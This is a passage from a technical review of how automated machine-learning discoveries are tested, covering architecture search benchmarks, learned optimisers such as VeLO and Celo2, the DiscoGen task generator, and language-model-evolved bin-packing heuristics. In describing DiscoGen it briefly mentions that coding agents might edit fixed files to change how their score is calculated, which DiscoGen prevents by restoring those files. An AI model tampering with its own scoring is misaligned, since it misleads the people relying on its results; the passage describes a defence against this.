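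| Dataset | Classes | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

On natural scenes and power lines, choosing an architecture by its ImageNet score would have been worse than choosing at random. The result for concrete is uninformative, because almost every network had an error below 0.5%.

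The number of classes mattered more than the subject of the images. Matching the number of classes raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.51. To check whether this was only an effect of having fewer images, Tuggener and colleagues made another small version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each, which raised the correlation much less. Depth seems to explain part of this, since the best networks on ImageNet had at least ten blocks in total, while the best on power lines and natural scenes had fewer.

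These correlations apply to networks that need similar amounts of computation, because the team chose all 500 from a narrow range. They would probably be stronger across a mix of small and large networks, since larger models often do better on many datasets. A developer who has already decided how much computation to use should still compare candidates on the target data, or at least on a dataset with a similar number of classes.

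### Robustness as a separate measurement

An architecture chosen for its accuracy on clean images may do badly on altered ones. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, measured this for the whole of NAS-Bench-201. Many of its 15,625 architectures are duplicates, which left 6,466 different networks. The team tested them on 15 kinds of corruption and four adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause a wrong answer. The simplest attack changes an image x to

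x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the network's loss and ε limits the change to each pixel. Stronger attacks repeat such a step many times.

Jung and colleagues found that the networks' rankings on different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated, so a network that handles blur well may do badly with noise. Average accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41% among networks with the same number of parameters. However, they tested only networks with ordinary training, whereas developers who expect attacks usually train on attacked images as well.

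In *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used adversarial training on 6,466 architectures, with three datasets and three random seeds. This took about 107,000 hours of processor time. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under a strong attack was 0.985, compared with 0.32 after ordinary training. The ranking under attack after adversarial training had a correlation of only 0.38 with the ranking under attack after ordinary training. A tester should therefore measure an architecture's robustness after the kind of training its users will apply.

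With this training, searching specifically for robustness gained little. Wu and colleagues ran a local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to an architecture. The networks it found averaged 47.8% accuracy under the strong attack when it scored candidates on clean images, and 48.1% when it scored them on attacked images. The most robust architecture in the search space had 48.2%.

Natural shifts may leave more room for improvement. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *NAS-OoD*, put shifted data into the search itself. Ordinary NAS chooses architectures on a validation set drawn from the training data. NAS-OoD replaces that set with altered images made by a generator, which learns to increase the validation loss while the search tries to reduce it:

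min over α, max over G, of L_val(w*(α), α, G(x)).

Here G is the generator and x is a training image. Extra loss terms encourage the generator to preserve each image's class. The network's own weights are still trained on the original images.

On NICO, a set of images of animals and vehicles in unfamiliar settings, NAS-OoD averaged 85.2% accuracy. DARTS scored 79.6%, the newer ISTA-NAS scored 83.6%, and randomly sampled architectures averaged 78.7%. The experiment did not include a random search that scored its candidates on the generated images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the shifted validation data and how much from the search method.

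Bai and colleagues also tested whether their architectures transferred to another task, recognising fingerprints from an unfamiliar model of phone sensor. An architecture found on the fingerprint data scored 98.8%, and those found on PACS scored 97.7% to 98.4%. But the architecture found on NICO's vehicles scored 90.7%, below the 93.1% of an ordinary ResNet-18. So a search that uses shifted data can still produce a design that suits some tasks better than others.

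### Architectures designed by language models

Language models can write the code for a network directly, which removes the need for a hand-built search space. But their training data includes the literature on successful architectures, so their designs may stay close to existing ones. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) found that smaller language models did slightly better than larger ones in its search, and suggests that stronger models may have memorised existing designs more accurately. It tested only three models, so this explanation is tentative.

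*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes AgentNAS, which combines the two approaches. A language model designs and tests up to 160 networks and picks the best. It then divides that network into up to 20 replaceable parts and writes up to eight alternatives for each. Finally, a conventional evolutionary search tries up to 160 combinations of these parts.

In tests on the ten tasks of NAS-Bench-360 and seven of the eight hidden datasets, AgentNAS beat the published results it was compared with on 11 of the 17. For the hidden datasets, the language model had access to the data but not to the name or subject of the task, and it identified the subject only for Chesseract. AgentNAS did better on Language, Gutenberg and GeoClassing, while older NAS methods did better on the four puzzles that an expert could solve. This comparison was demanding because it used the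 best of six older methods for each dataset.

NAS-Bench-360 is weaker evidence that the model can design a network for an unfamiliar task. For fluid flow, all three Claude models whose designs the team analysed proposed a Fourier neural operator, which experts already used for this problem.

AgentNAS also chooses how to train each network, so Jeong and colleagues retrained its architectures with the training recipe from einspace, an earlier neural architecture search system. The table shows test errors.

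| Task | einspace | AgentNAS architecture, einspace's recipe | AgentNAS architecture, its own recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 66.4% | 58.8% | 38.7% |
| CIFARTile | 37.2% | 18.0% | 8.5% |
| Chesseract | 38.1% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Language | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| NinaPro | 6.4% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| Darcy Flow | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.006 |

With equal training, AgentNAS's architectures still performed better on four of the six tasks. But the architecture accounted for only about 8 of the 28 points of improvement on spherical images, and the advantage disappeared on fluid flow.

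Most of the headline results come from one run per task. When the team repeated the six tasks above with ten seeds, the average error on spherical images was 45.2%, up from the headline figure of 38.7%. The 95% interval for that average is about 42% to 48%, close to GAEA DARTS's error of 48.2%, so AgentNAS's lead on this task is uncertain. On Language, the error rose from 0.5% to an average of 2.1%, which is no better than einspace's.

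In the repeated runs, the evolutionary search significantly improved the test results of the language model's own design on three of the six tasks. On NinaPro and Language, it improved the median validation score but not the test score, which can happen with overtuning. Random search over the same replaceable parts did about as well, with each method winning on three tasks. So most of AgentNAS's strength seems to come from the first design, its training recipe and the choice of alternatives for those parts.

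In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) reports a larger advantage over random search. Two language-model agents ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. After 50 experiments, their search had reached an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. The experiments covered only one task, so they do not show whether the agents' designs would work on another.

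There is little evidence that such gains last at larger scales. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) used Genesys, a system of language-model agents, to produce 1,162 designs for new language models. Genesys tested many designs at 14 million parameters and promoted the more promising ones through several sizes up to 350 million. The best designs beat known architectures, including GPT-2 and Mamba2, on six of nine benchmarks. These results are encouraging, but 350 million parameters is small for a language model, and the winners came from a very large pool. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that AgentNAS has not been tested at large scale either. They trained every network on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, which may have favoured small designs.

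### A minimum test

A fair test of a NAS method needs at least four steps:

1. Freeze the method, including its code, search space and settings, before choosing or revealing the test datasets. Use several datasets that differ in input shape, size, number of classes and type of output.
2. On each dataset, run the method and a random search in the same space with the same amount of computation. Also report the average of some randomly drawn architectures, which shows how much the space contributes without any search.
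3. Train the winners of both searches, and a standard fixed network, with the same recipe and the same budget for tuning it. If the method chooses its own recipe, report those results separately.
4. Repeat the whole process with several seeds, including the search, and compare the methods within each dataset.

The number of seeds needed depends on the task. In the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, training each of two networks five times would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 points for the difference between them. For two methods that vary as much as AgentNAS does on spherical images, five complete runs of each would give a margin of almost 6 points.

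If the claim is about one finished architecture, the tester can skip the new searches and retrain that architecture on each dataset, alongside random architectures from the same search space. If the claim is that the architecture will work in larger models, the tester should also train it and the closest-performing alternatives at several sizes, and check whether its advantage shrinks as size increases.

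## Testing learned optimisers and discovered training algorithms

An automated search can also design the procedure that trains a network, such as an optimiser or a loss function. Testers judge such a procedure by the models it trains, so every measurement takes at least one training run.

### Training a learned optimiser

Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, changes a network's weights w at each step t by the rule

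w_{t+1} = w_t − αg_t.

The gradient g_t points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. Adam, the usual choice for neural networks, also uses running averages of earlier gradients. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small neural network U, which has weights θ of its own:

w_{t+1} = w_t − U(g_t, …; θ).

In the nested loops introduced earlier, the inner loop now uses U to train a model on one task for N steps. The meta-loop adjusts θ to reduce the loss at the end of training, averaged over the meta-training tasks, E[ℓ_N(w_N(θ))]. The tester then freezes θ for the meta-test.

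Tracing the effect of θ through thousands of training steps is unstable, so meta-training programs often try small random changes to θ and move it towards the ones that lowered the loss.

A meta-test task can have new data, a larger network, a longer training run or an unfamiliar kind of learning problem. An optimiser that works under one of these changes may fail under another.

### VeLO's original results

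*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) introduced a learned optimiser of the same name, trained using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (a TPU is Google's AI chip). A program generated the meta-training tasks by combining different kinds of network, datasets and settings. Most of the networks were small, and the training runs lasted up to 20,000 steps at first and up to 200,000 later. VeLO has no learning rate to tune, and the user only specifies the number of training steps.

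The team first tested VeLO on 83 small tasks. They ran it for 10,000 steps and measured how many steps Adam, with a tuned learning rate, took to reach the same loss. Adam needed more steps on every task, and it needed over 4 times as many on about half of them and over 16 times as many on 14%. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single run of VeLO beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a variant of Adam.

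These tasks resembled the ones used for meta-training. On less familiar tasks, the results depended on what had changed.

| What changed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of network | Models of 3D scenes, and an unfamiliar type of image classifier | About as good as heavily tuned NAdamW, or better |
| Size of network | Image classifiers with up to 650 million parameters, and a language model with 8 billion | Fell behind on the largest classifiers, and was unstable on the language model |
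| Length of training | A network that predicts the energies of crystals | Better than tuned Adam up to about 150,000 steps, but worse from 200,000 |
| Kind of learning | Teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk by trial and error | Worse than Adam |

### An independent test of VeLO

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five standard optimisers at their default settings on four larger tasks from MLCommons, a benchmark for training algorithms.

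The target for each task was the best typical result that any optimiser had reached after 75% of the allowed time. The times each optimiser took to reach these targets were combined using performance profiles, the method that NAS-Bench-360 used for errors. An optimiser that is fastest on every task scores 1, and one that reaches none of the targets scores 0.

| Optimiser | Speed in reaching training targets | Speed in reaching validation targets |
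|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told to finish after 75% of the time | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Adam reached all four training targets, while VeLO reached only one and took 42% longer than Adam to reach it. On validation data, however, VeLO reached three of the four targets and Adam reached one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO benefited from fitting the training data less closely. On ImageNet, for example, VeLO had lower training accuracy than Adam (97.4% against 98.6%) but higher validation accuracy (72.9% against 69.9%). A user who wants a model that works on new images might still prefer VeLO, although its developers designed it to reduce training loss.

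One detail of the set-up favoured Adam, but it does not explain VeLO's low score. Adam's learning-rate schedule ended after about 75% of the run, which is also where the team measured the targets. VeLO was set to use the full run, and it tends to cut the loss sharply just before its planned end. When VeLO was set to finish at 75% instead, it did no better on the training targets.

The number of steps also needed tuning. With the full number, VeLO reached the training target for predicting molecular properties but missed the one for predicting clicks on adverts. With 75% of that number, it did the opposite.

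The two studies' results conflict even on individual tasks. When Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on six MLCommons tasks, tuned Adam beat it only on the molecule task. In the retest on four of the tasks, VeLO finished with a lower training loss than Adam only on the molecule task, though the differences were small on two of the others. The studies used different Adam settings, so part of VeLO's apparent advantage or disadvantage probably comes from how well the experimenters configured Adam.

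### Larger networks and longer runs

Later researchers tried to make learned optimisers generalise with far less computation. μLO (2024) combines a learned optimiser with μP, a way of scaling a network's starting weights and updates so that settings chosen for a narrow network also suit a wide one. In *Celo* (2025), Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues reduced meta-training to 24 GPU-hours and reported better results than tuned standard optimisers on a varied set of unseen tasks. But Celo did not generalise to large networks. Its developers later attributed this to Celo learning a step-size schedule as well as an update rule.

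Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, therefore learned only the update rule and left the learning rate to the user. They also rescaled each update Δ to a standard size:

w_{t+1} = w_t − ηΔ/‖Δ‖.

Here ‖Δ‖ is the root mean square of the update's entries, and η is the learning rate. An update rule learned on small networks then cannot take steps of the wrong size on large ones.

Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks, with pictures shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. The team then tested Celo2 in three ways:

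- **Larger networks.** It trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the size of the meta-training networks, and did better than both VeLO and AdamW, a standard version of Adam.
- **Longer training.** In a run of 50,000 steps on ImageNet, 25 times the longest meta-training run, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.
- **A new kind of learning.** On Atari video games, it did about as well as tuned AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score.

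These results are impressive for such a small meta-training set, but people designed part of the optimiser. For most of a network's weights, Celo2 passes its learned update through a step borrowed from Muon, a hand-designed optimiser from 2024, which rebalances the update so that a few directions do not dominate. For the remaining weights it uses AdamW. Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed from it only in the learned part. On a language model with 124 million parameters, the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Without repeated runs, a difference of 0.0005 is too small to attribute to the learned rule.

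Long runs are difficult partly because meta-training usually starts each run from random weights. The optimiser is therefore trained mostly on the early steps and little on the late ones, where its small errors have accumulated. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called ELO, which saves the network at the point in a run where the loss was lowest and starts 80% of later runs from a saved point. To keep training stable, the learned optimiser begins by imitating a hand-designed one and gradually takes over.

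ELO helped a simple learned optimiser most. After 50,000 steps of training on ImageNet with that optimiser, an image classifier's accuracy was 32.1% without ELO and 75.2% with it, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. For Celo2, which already worked well on long runs, accuracy rose only from 75.9% to 76.4%. The learned optimisers also needed stronger data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) than AdamW. A tester who used the augmentation that worked best with AdamW for all of them would have underrated the learned ones.

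Celo2 with ELO also beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. But Huang and colleagues had used the smaller model to decide which optimiser to imitate and the larger one to settle on the figure of 80%, so both tests were partly validation tasks. Muon did best at 1.3 billion parameters, a size they had not used for these choices. Size itself could also explain the change, and the team acknowledges that its optimisers generalise less well across network sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

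### A reinforcement-learning rule discovered from games

Google DeepMind applied the same nested design to reinforcement learning in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025. The discovered rule is a neural network that takes an agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets that the agent learns to match. The meta-loop adjusted this network so that agents trained with it earned more reward.

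The first version of the rule was discovered using 57 Atari games. It beat existing rules on those games and outperformed leading methods on Procgen, which was not used in its discovery. The second version was discovered using 103 environments, which included the Atari games, Procgen and a set of 3D tasks. It did about as well as the first on Atari and better on the other benchmarks, including some that neither version had seen. More varied discovery environments therefore seem to produce a more general rule. However, the second version had already seen Procgen, so the fair comparison is on benchmarks that neither version had seen.

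### How DiscoGen keeps the test tasks hidden

DiscoGen, a task generator by Goldie and colleagues, applies this test to AI agents that write algorithms as code. It covers 14 areas of machine learning, such as image classification and language modelling. A short configuration file specifies each task, including which parts of the code (modules) the agent may edit and which datasets are for meta-training and meta-testing.

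DiscoGen builds the meta-training part first and creates the meta-test code only after the agent has finished its algorithm, so the agent cannot find the names or details of the test datasets in any file. DiscoGen also restores any fixed files the agent has changed, which prevents the agent from altering how the score is calculated.

For an area with m modules, d datasets and b versions of the underlying code, the number of possible tasks is

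6b(2^m − 1)(3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1).

Each task has one of three goals (a high score, speed or low energy use) and one of two starting points (empty modules or working code), which gives six combinations. The agent must be able to edit at least one of the m modules, which leaves 2^m − 1 choices. Each of the d datasets can be used for meta-training, meta-testing or neither, and excluding arrangements that lack a meta-training or meta-testing set leaves 3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1. Multiplying these three counts gives about 1.7 million tasks for image classification, which has four modules and nine datasets.

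There are about 99 billion tasks in total, but this number greatly overstates their variety. About 98% are in one area, multi-agent reinforcement learning, and many differ only in how they divide up the same datasets. The team recommends choosing an area first and then a task within it.

### Results on DiscoBench

DiscoBench is a fixed set of just over 70 DiscoGen tasks for comparing agents. The agent writes one module in most tasks and every module in the rest. Goldie and colleagues gave three language models, Deepseek-v3.2, Devstral2 and GPT-OSS 120B, three attempts at each task. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the results do not show what the best agents can do now.

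The human baseline was the standard code for each task, left unedited. The team compared results using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of D points means winning a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of comparisons.

| | Valid solutions | Elo on meta-training tasks | Elo on meta-test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard human-written code | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| Deepseek-v3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 | 998 |
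| Devstral2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 |

The human code's lead over Deepseek-v3.2, the best agent, grew from 98 points to 146, equivalent to winning 70% of comparisons instead of 64%. This suggests that the agent's algorithms suited the datasets it had used to develop them. If we treat the errors in the four ratings as independent, the increase of 48 points has a margin of error of about 41, so it is probably real. The lead over Devstral2 grew by 35 points and the lead over GPT-OSS 120B shrank by 24, but both changes are within the margin of error.

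Agents often wrote code that had errors or worked only for the meta-training datasets, for example because it assumed images of one particular size. When agents had to write every module, only 18% to 41% of their attempts produced a valid solution.

In a separate experiment on some of the faster tasks, starting Deepseek-v3.2 from working code raised its success rate from 75.4% to 92.4%. But many of the resulting algorithms stayed close to the original, so the higher success rate is weak evidence that the agent can discover new algorithms.

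The team also used DiscoGen to improve the agent itself, which adds a third loop around the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the prompt for Deepseek-v3.2 up to 30 times, using feedback from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The team then tested each prompt on DiscoBench, including areas of machine learning not used in the tuning.

| Tasks used to tune the prompt | Familiar areas, meta-training | Familiar areas, meta-test | New areas, meta-training | New areas, meta-test |
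|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 979 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 985 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1031 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1005 | 1024 |

The meta-test ratings rise steadily with the number of tasks, but the meta-training ratings do not. A developer who looked only at meta-training results would have chosen the prompt tuned on 5 tasks for familiar areas and the one tuned on 10 for new areas. Using 30 tasks instead of one clearly helps in familiar areas, but the benefit is smaller in new areas, where the 95% intervals overlap.

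### Kernels written by coding agents

A kernel is a formula for how strongly a known value at one point should influence a prediction at another. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) had AI agents write kernels as short programs. In one set of experiments, the agents used five families of mathematical functions to develop kernels for predicting a function's values from a small sample of points. The team chose the best kernel using new examples from those families, then tested it unchanged on six other families.

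The table compares one discovered kernel with a neural network that learns a kernel from data. It uses a measure of prediction error that also penalises predictions that are too confident or too vague.

| | Familiar families | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered kernel | 0.540 | 0.601 |
| Learned network | 0.538 | 0.632 |

The network and the kernel performed almost equally on familiar families, so a test on those alone would have missed the difference on held-out families. That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and the network had 124 times as much training data. When the network had only the data available to the agents, it did significantly worse than the kernel, even after further training on the sample points from each new function.

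One successful kernel could be luck, so Suwandi and colleagues repeated the whole search, which also gives evidence about the search procedure itself. When a group of three language models wrote the programs, six of seven searches produced a kernel that beat the best standard one on the held-out families. The average improvement across all seven searches was 3%. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs, all seven searches produced a better kernel, with an average improvement of 8.3%.

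In a broader test, the team compared the discovered kernel with a standard kernel on 44 other functions, each over its usual range and over a range shifted to put its best point off-centre. The discovered kernel won only 44 of the 88 comparisons. It contains a fold that treats points on opposite sides of the centre as similar, which helps when a function is roughly symmetrical. It won 16 of the 20 most symmetrical cases, but only 15 of the 44 with shifted ranges. On real datasets, such as house prices and the strength of concrete, it won 4 of 16 comparisons.

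Symmetry probably also explains some of its success on the six held-out families. These had new names and formulas, but several are symmetrical about the centre, as are some of the families used in the search. Testing whether a discovered algorithm depends on such a property requires meta-test tasks that lack it.

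## Testing heuristics written by language models

A heuristic is a rule that finds a good answer to a problem quickly, without guaranteeing the best one. Delivery companies, for example, use heuristics to plan routes, because finding the shortest route through hundreds of stops can take too long. Language models can now write heuristics as short programs, but researchers often test these programs only on problems much like the ones used to develop them.

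### How the search works

Google DeepMind made the method widely known with FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023. People write a program that solves the problem except for one missing function, such as the rule for choosing the next stop. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Put the code of some of the best functions so far into a prompt.
2. Ask a language model for a new version.
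3. Run the new version on a set of sample problems and calculate its score.
4. Keep it if it scores well enough to replace a weaker one.

Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), from 2024, also asks the model to describe the idea behind each function in words. Some of its prompts ask for a function that departs from several earlier ones or reuses an idea they share, and others ask for changes to a single function or its constants, as Bömer, Koltermann and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Algorithmic Prompt-Augmentation for Efficient LLM-Based Heuristic Design for A\* Search*. For the packing problem described below, EoH needed about 2,000 queries to a language model, while FunSearch needed about a million. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, extends the method from single functions to whole codebases.

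### Checkable objects and reusable procedures

Some of these searches look for a single object. FunSearch, for instance, looked for large cap sets, which are collections of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. A program can check every group of three points and then count the points, which measures the result directly, so it doesn't matter whether the code that produced the cap set would work on any other problem.

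People will reuse a packing or routing heuristic on new problems, so its score on sample problems is only an estimate of how well it will do. As with trained models, selection and distribution shift can both make that estimate too high.

A heuristic's performance can drop a lot on new problems even when they come from the same distribution as the training problems. Bömer and colleagues evolved a heuristic for 20-by-20 sliding puzzles on ten training puzzles. It solved all ten, while two methods from the literature each solved five. On ten new puzzles from the same generator, it solved seven and the other two methods solved six each.

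Some procedures fall between the two types. An algorithm for multiplying matrices is reusable, but researchers can prove algebraically that it gives the right answer for every input, so only its speed on real hardware needs testing.

### Online bin packing

Most tests of evolved heuristics include online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next item is known. Every bin has the same capacity C, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. The standard rule, Best-Fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it and opens a new bin only when none has room.

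Suppose the capacity is 10 and the items have sizes 5, 6, 3, 4 and 2. The 5 goes into bin A and the 6 into bin B. Best-Fit puts the 3 into B, the fuller bin, which leaves 1 unit free. The 4 then goes into A, which also leaves 1 unit, so the 2 needs a third bin. Two bins would have been enough if the 3 had gone into A, because the 4 would have filled B and the 2 would have filled A.

An evolved heuristic replaces the word "fullest" with a formula. It gives each bin with enough room a score, based on the size of the item and the free space, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. Researchers compare heuristics by their excess bins,

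(bins used − L)/L, where L is the total size of the items divided by C.

In the example L is 2, so Best-Fit's excess is 50%. On long sequences it is usually a few per cent.

### A test on 6,064 packing problems

EoH's developers tested its packing heuristic on 30 problems, all with item sizes drawn from one Weibull distribution, which produces mostly medium-sized items. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five evolved heuristics on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets, with between a few dozen and a million items. Many of the datasets were designed for packing with all the items known in advance, so they shuffled the items to keep the order from revealing a good packing.

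The evolved heuristics were compared with Best-Fit and four other hand-written rules. First-Fit puts each item in the earliest opened bin with room, Worst-Fit in the emptiest, and Almost Worst-Fit in the second emptiest. Next-Fit keeps only one bin open at a time.

The table lists the evolved heuristics. The third column gives each heuristic's excess bins on the longest sequences of the kind used to develop it, with Best-Fit's result in brackets.

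| Heuristic | Developed by | Excess on familiar data | Result on the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS1 | FunSearch, sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 | 2.47% (4.94%) | Second overall |
| FS2 | FunSearch, same data | 3.84% (4.94%) | Best on one dataset, poor overall |
| FSW | FunSearch, Weibull sizes | 0.37% (4.00%) | Last on every dataset |
| EoH | EoH, Weibull sizes | 0.56% (4.00%) | Never best or worst |
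| EoC | EoH without the descriptions in words, Weibull sizes | – | Fourth overall, best on one dataset |

On familiar data with 10,000 items, FSW had less than a tenth of Best-Fit's excess. Across the 12 datasets, however, its excess averaged 113.21%, compared with 5.85% for Best-Fit. This means FSW used, on average, more than twice as many bins as the lower bound L. It came last even on a dataset whose item sizes follow a different Weibull distribution. The 113.21% and 5.85% figures must be averages because Best-Fit's excess on one dataset alone was 9.6%, although one chart in the paper labels them as sums over the datasets.

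Best-Fit had the lowest or joint lowest excess on 10 of the 12 datasets. FS1 was close behind on most of them, so an evolved heuristic can generalise fairly well. EoH's developers had found EoH better than EoC on Weibull data, but EoC was generally better in all of Sim and colleagues' tests.

The 12 datasets are not a random sample of real packing problems. One random generator supplied 3,840 of the 6,064 instances, and researchers designed some of the others to be difficult. A warehouse whose items followed FSW's training distribution would still do much better with FSW than with Best-Fit.

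### Why retuning did not help

The evolved functions contain constants, such as penalties and cut-offs, which might have been badly chosen. Sim and colleagues retuned these constants with irace, a standard tuning program, using five problems for each heuristic. For EoC, they tried every combination of values for its two constants and found nothing better.

Retuning hardly changed the results on the 12 datasets. FSW improved the most, but its excess fell by only 0.88% of its original value, which would leave it at about 112%. FS1 got worse, even on familiar data, where its excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%. Five problems were probably too few to set its many constants.

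The tuning problems came from the same distributions that FunSearch and EoH had used, so irace had no reason to prefer constants that work elsewhere. Retuning also leaves the form of the function unchanged. FSW starts with the score

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³,

where s is the size of the item, b is the free space in the bin and c is the most free space in any bin. It then makes the score negative unless the item fits exactly, and subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. No choice of exponents removes this dependence on a neighbouring bin.

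Sim and colleagues suggest that the heuristics are too specialised for any amount of tuning to help. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they never tuned the constants on a broad mix of problems.

### Instance space analysis

An average over datasets doesn't show which kinds of problem suit each heuristic. Instance space analysis addresses this by drawing a map of problems (instances) and marking where each method does best. Sim and colleagues used it as follows:

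1. **Create problems that each heuristic wins.** They started with random item sizes from 20 to 100 and used an evolutionary algorithm to rearrange the items until the chosen heuristic needed fewer bins than all the others. They made 100 problems for each heuristic except Next-Fit, for which they found none.
2. **Describe each problem with numbers.** They treated the sequence of item sizes as a time series, calculated 209 features and kept the ten most useful.
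3. **Draw the map.** They projected the ten features onto two dimensions, choosing a projection in which the features and the heuristics' performance change as steadily as possible across the map.
4. **Mark the winner of each problem** and look for regions where one heuristic dominates.

The evolved and hand-written heuristics mostly won in different regions, with some overlap in the middle. FS1's region overlapped with Best-Fit's, while each heuristic developed on Weibull data had a small region of its own. The map doesn't show how common each kind of problem is in practice, because the team searched for problems that each heuristic would win.

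The team then ran each heuristic on the 800 problems created for the others. The table shows how often each heuristic came within 1% of the best result on problems where it did not get the best result itself, and the same figure for the 12 datasets.

| Heuristic | Created problems | The 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FS2 | 28% | 27% |
| FS1 | 20% | 30% |
| Best-Fit | 12% | 40% |
| EoC | 10% | 13% |
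| EoH | 1% | 1% |
| FSW | 0% | 0.1% |

FS1 and FS2 beat Best-Fit on the created problems but not on the datasets. This is probably because the created problems all had item sizes from 20 to 100, the same range that FunSearch had used to develop the two heuristics, and only the order of the items changed.

### What the evolved heuristics do

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, October 2025) explains why FS1 and FSW beat Best-Fit on their own data. FS1 puts an item into the tightest-fitting bin if this leaves a gap of 7 units or less. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, so it never leaves a gap between these two sizes.

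Avoiding small gaps makes sense for FS1 because its training items were never smaller than 20. If an item of size 70 arrives and the only open bin has 85 units free, Best-Fit uses that bin and leaves 15 units that no later item can fill. FS1 opens a new bin and leaves the 85 units free for an item that fits more closely.

FSW's code was much harder to interpret, so Herrmann and Pallez compared its choices with those of Worst-Fit on 50,000 items. They found that FSW roughly follows the same principle as FS1. It puts each item in a bin that the item fits exactly, if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the emptiest bin if more than about 20 units would remain, and opens a new bin if not. The number 20 appears nowhere in FSW's code, and only about 8% of the items in its training distribution are smaller than 20 units.

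They turned the principle into a rule with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item fits somewhere with at most a units left over, use the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise, apply an ordinary rule, such as First-Fit or Worst-Fit, to the bins that would have at least b units left.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

On FS1's distribution, the First-Fit version with a = 5 and b = 24 used 2.71% fewer bins than Best-Fit and 0.71% fewer than FS1. On FSW's distribution, the Worst-Fit version with a = 1 and b = 21 used 3.39% fewer bins than Best-Fit and 0.12% fewer than FSW. Finding the thresholds took a few minutes on a laptop.

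When Herrmann and Pallez chose new thresholds for other uniform and Weibull distributions, the best version of their rule beat all the evolved heuristics on those too. The comparison favours their rule because the evolved heuristics kept their original constants, but it shows that retuning can work when the formula has a suitable form. With fixed thresholds, the simple rule is as specialised as the evolved heuristics. If most items are small, it can use up to C/(C − b) times as many bins as necessary, which is at most 27% more for a capacity C = 100 and b = 21.

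Testers can also use the explanation to decide where to look for failures. The principle depends on having few small items and enough later items to fill the saved space. Best-Fit beat FS1 on sequences of fewer than 90 items, even when they came from FS1's own distribution.

Many tests still change only the length of the sequence, and they make it longer, which is easier. *POETS* (2026) follows FunSearch in developing heuristics on 5,000 Weibull items and testing them on 10,000, and calls the longer sequences out-of-distribution. FSW's excess falls from 3.66% with 1,000 items to 0.69% with 5,000 and 0.37% with 10,000, so the longer test should be easier for a heuristic of this kind. *EPOCH* (October 2026) also uses Weibull items for bin packing, and tests generalisation in route planning by changing the number of cities.

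### Evolving the problems too

If a fixed set of sample problems produces heuristics that work well only on similar problems, the search can keep changing the problems. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* with a game between heuristics and programs that generate problems. In each of eight rounds, they scored every heuristic against every generator and calculated the mixture of generators that was hardest for the heuristics. A language model then wrote a new heuristic to do well against that mixture and a new generator to expose weaknesses in the current heuristics.

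The table shows excess bins for Best-Fit, for EoH trained on a fixed distribution, and for the same search with changing problems.

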